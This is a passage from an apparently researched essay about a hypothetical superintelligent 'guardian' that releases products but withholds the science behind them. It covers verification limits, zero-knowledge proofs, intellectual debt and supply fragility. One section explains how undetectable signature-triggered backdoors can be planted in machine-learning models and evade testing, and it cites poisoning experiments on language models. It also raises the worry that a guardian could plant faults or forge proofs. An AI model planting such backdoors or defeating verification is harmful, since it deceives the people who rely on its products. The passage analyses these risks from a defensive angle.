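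Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should conclude from a period of perfect operation. If the observer has no earlier beliefs about the system and it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a product has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure has to watch it run for a billion hours without failure first.

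Observers can justify more confidence in a product if they start with good reasons for it, such as a simple design or a well-tested theory of how the system behaves. The public would have no such theory for a guardian's product. It could look at the guardian's record instead, but even a perfect record provides limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a design method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 200 perfect products, that chance is 201/202, which leaves about a 1 in 200 chance that the next one is flawed. The formula also assumes that the next product is similar to the earlier ones, which would be doubtful if the guardian had just moved into a new field.

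Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, but testers then had to ask whether the simulator and the program that marked the answers were reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can establish depends on the system and on what people already know about similar systems.

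### Faults that someone planted

All these calculations concern accidental faults, which turn up in testing about as often as in use. But whoever knows the trigger for a planted fault can avoid activating it during the tests and use it afterwards. An aligned guardian would not plant a fault to harm people, but the public might be relying largely on its products to judge whether it is aligned. A thief or one of the guardian's builders might also have tampered with its designs.

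*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train an AI model to approve or refuse loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on a sample of past applications. But the company has added a back door, so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. The company can then charge applicants for making that change.

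One way to build the back door uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but which a program can check without the key. The company adds a hidden check to the model that looks for a valid signature in the less important digits of each application. If there is one, the model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Someone who can only send in applications and read the answers has practically no chance of finding one on which the altered model differs from the original. Collecting examples from the company's customers does not help, since nobody can forge a new signature from old ones.

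Suppose a random application has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature. A bank that ran a billion tests a second for 100 years would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the trigger. From the rule of three, the bank could correctly conclude that hardly any random applications set off the back door. But the company's customers don't submit random applications, so a low rate in testing doesn't limit how often the back door will open in use.

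Inspecting the model may not help. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a back door that stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training method, except that it secretly chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no practical test can distinguish this model from one without a back door, even after the company reveals those numbers.

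Some back doors are easier to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it in the same way. In experiments on four language models, no back door both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. Goldwasser and colleagues plant their back doors in other ways, so the earlier result still holds. A guardian that designed the whole product could use those methods too.

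Owners can sometimes disable a back door without finding it. Adding random noise to each input may spoil the trigger, but the owner needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Further training may not work, since the back doors based on signatures can survive it. Prevention is more promising when the maker has to follow a standard method. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the maker used them, which would also have removed the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this is much harder if the customer is also paying for the maker's expertise, and people would rely on a guardian's expertise for everything.

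Drugs could also have triggers. A designer might make a tablet that is harmless until the patient swallows a second substance that no trial included.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

Cryptographers have found ways to prove some claims without giving away the reasons for them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, and a common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Bob holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or does not. He brings them out again and asks Alice whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would answer 20 times in a row correctly with a probability of

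1 / 2²⁰ ≈ one in a million

Bob becomes nearly certain that the balls differ, but he does not learn which is red. He knew the right answer each time before Alice gave it, so he learns nothing else from her answers.

In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere used the technique to support a claim about work they kept secret. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced improved circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) that could break the 256-bit elliptic curve behind Bitcoin. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do it in minutes. Earlier estimates required nearly 20 times as many qubits. The researchers withheld the circuits but worried that an estimate without evidence would spread fear and damage confidence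 in cryptocurrencies.

Their proof concerns the addition of two points on the curve, a step the attack repeats many times. A public program runs a secret circuit on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs, checks every answer, and counts the qubits and operations. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the program finished without an error and that the circuit stayed within the announced limits, but reveals nothing else about the circuit. By the rule of three, a circuit that passes all these tests could still be wrong on about one input in 3,000, which is acceptable because the attack tolerates occasional errors.

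A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the program that does the checking. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the security company used bugs in that program in April to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than a security company at finding such bugs.

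The guardian might also break the mathematics behind the proofs. The short proofs that Google published are secure only if the prover cannot break another kind of elliptic curve, and a guardian that broke it could prove false claims. People would do better to use proofs that work like the game with the balls, where even an infinitely clever Alice could not beat the odds. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a wide range of mathematical claims have zero-knowledge proofs with this property, as long as secure encryption is possible. The secret is then safe only if the people checking the proof cannot break the encryption, which suits a guardian far more capable than they are.

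About two months later, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published circuits roughly as efficient as the ones Google had kept secret (Gidney, 2026, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*). Craig Gidney, a member of the Google team, had expected this because the team's earlier papers on related problems contained the key ideas. He now thinks the team should have just published the circuits. A zero-knowledge proof attracts attention, reveals to rivals that a solution exists, and shows criminals whom to threaten. A guardian would have less to fear from threats, and it would not have published the earlier papers. But if it used such a proof to justify closing a field, it would still reveal that there was something dangerous to find.

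### Comparing sealed objects

Arms inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method based on zero-knowledge proofs. It starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. The host country then has to show that other warheads match it.

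The host fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors on the far side. The pattern of neutrons that get through would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector in advance with a count that cancels the pattern out. Suppose 600 neutrons should pass through a genuine warhead and reach one detector. The host loads that detector with 400, so the inspector reads 1,000. Every other detector also reads about 1,000, which gives the inspector a blank picture. If a fake lets 750 neutrons through at that point, the total is 1,150. Random variation would usually be only about 30, so the extra 150 would expose the fake.

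A dishonest host might load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A host that has loaded one set falsely has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, so its chance of escaping detection for ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

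In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and a colleague demonstrated the method with steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. They could distinguish a matching arrangement of cubes from an altered one.

Inspectors could use a similar method to check the guardian's implants without opening them, by confirming that they match a reference implant that has gone through trials. Otherwise the guardian, or a thief in its factory, could submit good implants for testing and distribute different ones. But a match would not show that the reference implant is safe, and neutrons would not detect a change in the software or a hardware change too small to affect the count.

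### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof about software can cover every possible input, including a secret trigger that no random test would find. Programs such as Lean check proofs line by line, so a reader does not need to follow the argument. The reader still has to trust the small part of Lean that does the checking and confirm that the theorem states the right property. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checkable proofs of major theorems, so mathematicians could accept the results before they understood them.

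A guardian could use the same method to prove that an implant's program never orders more than a certain dose. Publishing the proof might reveal a good deal about the program, but the guardian could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid one. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh described a system that does this for Lean proofs of public statements. It could handle many theorems, though not all.

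Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may not match the description. A program may order the right dose while a faulty valve delivers ten times as much. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### Which claims people could check

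| Claim | How people could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet contains the stated molecule | Ordinary chemical analysis | What the molecule does in the body |
| This implant is the same as those in the trials | A comparison like the warhead check | Differences that the detectors cannot see, and whether the original was safe |
| The implant's program never orders an overdose | A machine-checked proof, in zero knowledge if necessary | Whether the implant runs that program, and whether its sensors and valves work |
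| The fabricator refuses every design on a public list | The same kind of proof | Dangerous designs that are not on the list |
| The guardian's simulation predicts no serious harm | A zero-knowledge proof that the simulation ran and gave that result | Whether the simulation resembles a human body |
| The drug causes no serious harm in the long run | Trials and records of use | Harms too rare or too slow for the trials to find |

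These methods are most useful for software because programmers can state exactly what a program should do. Nobody can define "safe for people" as precisely. The guardian could try to prove that its antiviral was safe, but the proof would have to start from a theory of the human body and of viruses, and much of that theory would be restricted. Publishing the theory would reveal the restricted information. If the guardian instead kept the theory hidden inside the zero-knowledge proof, people would learn only that some theory implies the drug is safe, and a false theory could imply that too.

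## What is lost when people use what they do not understand?

Even if people could be certain that the antiviral was safe, they would not know why it worked. They already take some medicines without knowing this. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people start using something they have found to work and leave the explanation for later.

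### Answers first, explanations later

The best-known case is aspirin, which a chemist at Bayer made in 1897. Zittrain dates the first convincing explanation to 1995, but researchers worked out how the drug works in stages. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. In 1995 other researchers published a detailed picture of how the drug blocks the enzyme that makes them.

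The explanation was useful. Aspirin permanently disables the enzyme, and platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, cannot replace it. This is why a small daily dose can help prevent heart attacks. Chemists also learned that the enzyme has two forms, and designed painkillers to block only the one more closely linked to inflammation, hoping to spare the stomach. Merck withdrew one of these, Vioxx, in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, so trials were still necessary even with a theory.

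Patients would have lost far more by waiting for Vane's explanation than they lost by taking a drug nobody could explain. Zittrain accepts this in *Intellectual Debt*, his longer account of the idea, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its workings were unknown. Intellectual debt can be sensible because it lets people benefit from something before they understand it. It can also help them understand it, since a pill that relieves pain gives researchers a good reason to study pain.

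The risks of using something without understanding it appear in unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that anyone would still have seen a cat, but Google's image-recognition system classified it as guacamole with very high confidence. Its builders could not have predicted this from the system's good record, and they had no theory of how it recognised cats that might have helped them foresee it.

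Debts can also compound when opaque systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the two cheapest copies of a book about flies on Amazon cost $1.7 million and $2.1 million. Both sellers were setting their prices by formula. Every day one charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first one's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

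0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a $100 book passes $1.7 million in 41 days. Each formula was reasonable by itself. The first seller wanted to charge slightly less than the competition, and Eisen guessed that the second did not have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. Eisen could work this out because the formulas were simple. Zittrain expects much less predictable results from thousands of machine-learning systems that react to one another.

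### A debt that people may not repay

In these examples nobody knows the answer. Zittrain compares machine learning to a magic trick with no magician who knows the secret. A guardian would know the secret, which in some ways makes the debt safer, since it could warn people about drug interactions and patients at risk. Because it holds the theory, it would also notice early when the theory begins to fail, and it could act even though its customers would not understand the reason.

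But people could never clear this intellectual debt by working out how the antiviral works, because the guardian would forbid the attempt. Anyone with a laboratory was free to find out how aspirin worked. Zittrain points out that ordinary debt moves control from the borrower to the lender. Nobody was in the lender's position with aspirin, but the guardian would be with the antiviral. Doctors who wanted to know why the drug had failed in a particular patient could learn only what the guardian chose to tell them.

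The guardian would also be choosing to keep people ignorant of how its products work. Nobody wronged patients in 1900 by failing to explain how aspirin worked, because nobody knew. A patient taking a drug the guardian developed could reasonably ask it to justify withholding the explanation, but would have trouble judging the answer without some of the withheld knowledge.

Zittrain recommends keeping a kind of balance sheet that records where people rely on answers that they have no theory to explain, so that researchers know which gaps to fill first. A guardian could publish one too. People could use it to see how much they were taking on trust, but anyone reading it could also see where there was something to find.

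### Is understanding valuable in itself?

Some philosophers would say that people would still lack something valuable even if the guardian supplied every product they asked for and answered every practical question about using it.

The difficulty of saying what knowledge adds to correct opinion goes back to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates remarks that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets there just as surely as one who knows the way. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), concluded that knowledge is worth no more than its ingredients, such as truth and good reasons, but that understanding is worth more than its own. On this view, people understand a subject when they grasp how its facts fit together and explain one another. Stephen Grimm disagrees with Kvanvig about how far understanding differs from knowledge,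 and treats understanding as knowledge of causes. Someone who understands a thing can see how a change in one part would affect the rest.

Duncan Pritchard gives an example that closely fits product-only release. A house burns down, and an expert tells the owner that faulty wiring was to blame. The owner tells his young son. The son now knows why the house burned down, because he heard it from someone reliable, but he does not understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Doctors would be in much the same position if the guardian told them only that its drug "blocks a step in infection". Pritchard counts understanding as an achievement, meaning a success that comes from a person's own ability, and thinks that achievements of this kind are valuable for their own sake.

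Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) argues that much of an achievement's value comes from its difficulty. For Bradford, an achievement is a difficult process that competently produces a result, and the effort can be worth something even if the result is not. People who received the tablet would have only the result, because the guardian would have made the effort.

This does not mean that the guardian would spoil a subject for people simply by getting there first. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. The theorem says, among other things, that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a third cube. Gowers wrote out the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those differences:

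1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

Every entry in the last row is 3 × 2 × 1. For fourth powers it is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. This did not prove the theorem, and Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. But when Gowers later studied such sequences at school or university, they made much better sense because of the hours he had spent playing with them. A rule against working on the problem would have deprived him of that understanding, whereas Euler's earlier solution did not.

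Few people understand most of what they already use, though. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks lower after trying to write out how each one worked. Most patients who took the guardian's tablet would therefore lose very little that they have now.

Most people use locks without understanding them, but somebody does understand them, and anyone curious enough can learn. In a restricted field, no human would have that understanding or be allowed to seek it. This would be a serious loss for the few people who would have spent their lives on virology, while everyone else would lose an opportunity that hardly any of them would have taken.

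None of these philosophers offers a way to weigh that loss against lives, and it would be very odd to let people die of an infection because nobody could explain the cure. But a guardian would not have to choose between understanding and lives, because closing the field removes the understanding whether or not any products follow. Someone who values understanding highly has a reason to oppose the ban, or to want it narrower, but hardly any reason to refuse the tablet once the ban is in place.

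### Scientists who study somebody else's science

In June 2000 the journal *Nature* published a one-page story by Ted Chiang, written as an editorial from the future. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, have left everyone else behind in science. They share their findings through a digital link that ordinary brains cannot use, and 25 years have passed since anyone sent the journal original research. The human scientists who have not given up interpret metahuman work. They decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers, take devices apart to find the physical principles behind them, or watch metahuman laboratories from a distance.

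Critics in the story call interpreting the metahumans' work a waste of time, like Native Americans researching bronze smelting when they could get steel tools from Europe. The narrator answers that people are not competing with the metahumans, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. Human scientists might also notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would let ordinary people gradually raise their own intelligence to the metahuman level.

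Whether this is still science depends on how the interpreters work. If they only repeated what the metahumans told them, it would be closer to translation. But in Chiang's story experiments have confirmed one of the decipherments, so at least some interpreters make claims that could be false and test them. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics*, by a theoretical physicist who calculates how subatomic particles collide, compares their work to research in that field. Physicists there often work out a formula by a slow, established method, then search it for patterns that may point to an unnoticed principle. The slow method already contains every pattern, much as the metahumans already have every result, but people still have to find the patterns before they can use them.

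On this argument, people who studied the guardian's products would be doing science, much as a biologist does who studies a virus without being given an explanation of it. But the guardian would have good reason to make its products hard to study, and nobody designed the virus that way. The work on devices in Chiang's story is reverse engineering, which a guardian would have to prevent in a restricted field. Human scientists under a guardian would therefore be worse off than those in the story, where the metahumans publish their results and do not seem to mind who takes their machines apart.

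Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, read the story as partly about power over who makes knowledge. In the story, a difference in ability determines who makes it, whereas a guardian would impose a rule that also excluded people capable of the work.

### What people have learned from better players

People have some experience of learning from machines that surpass them, mostly in board games. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move's score is 100 minus the gap between the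 two in percentage points. If KataGo's choice gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gave 52, the move scores 97.

The scores had hardly changed in 66 years, but they rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Novel moves, which created a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game, improved by about 1.1. Before 2016 a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than an ordinary one. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse, so players lost little by breaking with tradition.

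The professional Go players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved, as did moves after the twentieth, when almost every game has departed from known sequences. Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so they could not prove that the programs caused the improvement, but the timing makes it likely.

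Chess players have also learned from ideas hidden inside a program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the numbers inside AlphaZero for ideas that its games contained and human games did not. They kept the ideas that another AI could learn and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines of play for those puzzles, and then tried a new set on the same ideas.

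| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. These are small numbers, the second set may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines.

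The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they had understood something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop straight on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to tempt an enemy pawn into attacking it, and then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever. The teaching failed for another idea, which was to accept a loss of material in return for space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson missed a related one afterwards.

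Neither the Go programs nor AlphaZero gave explanations in words. Go players could have a program evaluate any position and show how play might continue, and the chess players had AlphaZero's calculations. As experts, they could work out many of the reasons themselves. Product-only release would give people nothing comparable in a restricted field. If the guardian released enough for experts to learn this way, they would be learning the restricted science, which would count as leakage. In fields it left open, the guardian could teach as much as people wanted.

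### What people forget

People who use a machine without learning from it may lose skills they already had. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI in some colonoscopies to help find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

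The doctors may have got used to letting the AI do some of the looking. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain some of the fall. Three months is too short to show whether such a loss lasts.

Workers can feel a loss of this kind even when the results improve. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah recalls pulp-mill operators whom the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s. They had judged pulp by its feel until computers arrived and they had to watch numbers on screens instead. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but one operator compared the job to riding a powerful horse while "someone is sitting behind you on the saddle holding the reins".

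A doctor who prescribed the antiviral might have few skills of this kind to lose, since nobody can cure most viral infections by hand. The skills most at risk would be those of researchers in the closed field and neighbouring fields. People would need those skills if they ever had to rebuild the technology themselves.

People may not notice how little they understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists who rely on AI are vulnerable to illusions of understanding. These scientists may mistake a tool's accurate predictions for their own understanding of a subject, or think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. Messeri and Crockett drew on earlier research in psychology and the social sciences and did not measure the effect in scientists who use AI. A guardian that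 openly refused to explain its antiviral would be less likely to create such illusions, because people would know they lacked the theory. The danger would be greater if it gave them a simplified explanation that satisfied them.

### The mathematicians' dispute

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing about a milder version of this loss, as AI systems began to solve major open problems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the geometer William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned that rapidly producing true-or-false answers could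 destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of it but did not sign. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems, and Gowers did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), replied that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, and a whole community may likewise have to interpret an AI's proof.

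The dispute sharpened on 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 research papers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found some tremendous ideas in the papers but called the writing atrocious. Calegari still doubted that solving problems could finish a subject, any more than the periodic table finished chemistry. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, predicted that once mathematicians understood the new ideas, they would do many things with them, some of practical value. Aaronson added that this is a reason to keep people at the centre of the work, unless they are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argued that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but not protect unsolved problems just to keep a familiar way of working.

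In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a July 2026 post, Gowers worries more about mathematics losing its shared culture than about AI taking the fun out of research. He would miss the fun, but finds it hard to tell everyone else to wait much longer for results so that a tiny number of people can enjoy the struggle. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the books would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the tradition would take decades. He fears that AI could have the same effect more slowly, if people no longer saw any reason to spend years becoming experts.

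Gowers suggests changing what mathematicians admire as a remedy. If one person gets an AI to solve an important problem and another works through the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it, the second person should get most of the credit. Gowers also admits that a future AI might explain solutions better than any person could.

All of this assumes that the AI's proofs are public. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, says that a proof gives certainty and shows why its conclusion is true, and that nobody should need proprietary knowledge to follow it. A guardian could instead give a zero-knowledge proof of a theorem from a restricted field. Mathematicians would be certain that the theorem was true, but they would have nothing to interpret or explain to one another.

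## How fragile is a civilization with one supplier of technology?

People who cannot explain a product usually cannot make another one. This hardly matters while the guardian keeps supplying the products, but any single supplier can fail. People's losses would then depend partly on how long each product keeps working without the guardian.

The strong material would last longest. A bridge built from it might stand for a century without the guardian's help. But if a cable broke, engineers would have to replace it with steel, so they couldn't repair a bridge whose span was too long for steel cables.

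Patients would use up the antiviral, but governments could store several years' supply. In 2006 Robbe Lyon and colleagues published tests of 122 medicines from American government stockpiles. 88 per cent of the batches were still good at least a year after their expiry dates, and the average extension was five and a half years. Viruses can change in that time, though. Influenza became so resistant to amantadine that in January 2006 American health officials told doctors to stop prescribing it for flu. Stored antivirals could become useless in the same way, even if they were well preserved, and someone would then have to design a new drug.

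The fabricator would need repairs, raw materials and new designs. If it could make all its own parts, its owners could keep replacing it indefinitely, but this ability is also part of what makes it so dangerous. The guardian would have to decide in advance what the fabricator should do if they lost contact. If it had to check every design with the guardian, it would stop working when the guardian did, leaving hospitals without spare parts. If it carried on without limits, nobody would be monitoring what it made. As a compromise, it could keep making a fixed list of harmless objects.

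### The molybdenum-99 shortage

Hospitals already depend on one product that nobody can store. Doctors inject technetium-99m, a radioactive form of technetium, to see how well blood reaches the heart or whether a cancer has spread to the bones. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Current Trends in the Supply and Utilisation of Medical Radioisotopes* (2025) puts its use at over 30 million procedures a year. It loses half its radioactivity every six hours, so hospitals draw it as they need it from a container of molybdenum-99, which gradually decays into it. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 66 hours, so the share left after t hours is

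2^(−t/66)

This is 17 per cent after a week and about one part in 1,900 after 30 days. Someone has to make more every week.

In 2009 two old reactors made most of the world's molybdenum-99, which is used in medical imaging. According to the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016), the NRU reactor at Chalk River in Canada, which started up in 1957, provided about 40 per cent. The High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, which dates from 1961, provided about 30 per cent. In May 2009 the Canadian reactor's vessel leaked, and repairs took 14 months. The Dutch reactor closed for a month in 2009 and then for six months in 2010, while its operators repaired the cooling pipes. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Medical radioisotopes*, the shortage at times reached 70 per cent of world demand. Europe could not make up the loss because it had too few plants to extract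 molybdenum from the irradiated uranium.

Many patients had to wait. The Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Survey shows effects of isotope supply disruption on nuclear medicine sites* found that Canadian heart, bone and lung scans in October 2009 were down 21.8 per cent on a year earlier, or about 12,000 scans at the hospitals and clinics that replied. The Dutch reactor was running again that month, so the shortage was worse at other times. *SNM*, on the medical news site AuntMinnie, reports an American survey that year in which 75 per cent of nuclear medicine doctors were postponing tests. More than a third of the postponements lasted over a month.

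Other patients got an older and less precise test with radioactive thallium. Venkatesh Murthy and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined the records of two million older Americans who had heart scans in the years around 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *Experts show diagnostic impact from shortage of radioactive stress test tracer* (2016), technetium's share of one common type of heart scan fell from 65 to 49 per cent during the shortage. Over 5,700 additional patients had a coronary angiography, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. The researchers could not tell why from the records, but they suspect that thallium scans gave more false alarms.

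The industry tried several remedies. Reactor operators began to coordinate their maintenance, and a Polish reactor started making molybdenum-99 in 2010. Suppliers agreed to back each other up. The Nuclear Energy Agency proposed that they also pay for enough spare capacity to replace the largest reactor, which it put at 35 per cent above demand. The unit in this trade is the "six-day curie", the radioactivity left six days after a shipment leaves the plant. With demand at 9,000 of these a week, the target was

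9,000 × 1.35 = 12,150

Even this would not have been enough in 2013, when the Dutch reactor and a South African one were shut down at the same time. Hospitals also seem to have learned to manage with less. *Challenges and future options for the production of lutetium-177* reports that weekly demand fell from about 12,000 six-day curies to 9,000.

The supply is still fragile. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, six reactors now make about 95 per cent of it, and only one of the six is less than 50 years old. In late 2022, closures together stopped nearly all processing in Europe. The Dutch reactor shut down unexpectedly again in October 2024, and the shortage returned. The American company NorthStar entered the market and then left it, blaming rising costs and government-subsidized foreign competitors.

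Dependence also makes it harder to stop a supplier that is doing something unsafe. In 2007 the Canadian reactor stayed closed because its cooling pumps lacked the earthquake-resistant backup power that its licence required. Parliament passed an emergency law that overruled the nuclear regulator and let the reactor restart before the work was complete. A public that relied on a guardian for most of its medicine would find it far harder to insist on a shutdown.

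### One faulty update

A shortage builds up over days or weeks, but a faulty update can stop millions of machines within an hour or so. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the computer. Early on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file describing suspicious activity for the software to detect. The file made the software check a 21st value in a list that had only 20, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

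CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started, and technicians often had to delete the file from each one by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike had tested this kind of file, but in the earlier versions the 21st check accepted anything, so the fault did not show. Some cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of the software, but they still received the file because that setting did not apply to such files. The company has since started releasing these files in stages.

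A guardian could also send out its updates in stages, but that takes time. Security companies send new files quickly because attackers move quickly, and a guardian updating its implants against a fast-moving epidemic would also have to choose between speed and caution.

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Most businesses were unaffected, and technicians could look up the fix on other computers. If one guardian supplied nearly all the world's advanced machines, a shared fault might leave people without the tools to repair it.

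### How know-how disappears

People can lose the ability to make something within a single working life. One example is Fogbank, the secret warhead material that did not work properly without an accidental impurity. In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was preparing to refurbish a warhead that contained it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records from the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The main factory was gone, though a small pilot plant remained.

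In 2000 the agency considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. It allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. It also stopped paying for tests at the pilot plant in 2003 and didn't resume until 2004. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million. In its own review of an earlier project, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

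NNSA denied having lost the recipe for FOGBANK. It described the trouble as normal for restarting a complicated process, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the restart harder (answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). Bad management clearly caused some of the delay. Even so, a rich government with several weapons laboratories needed about eight years to remake a material it had produced in the 1980s.

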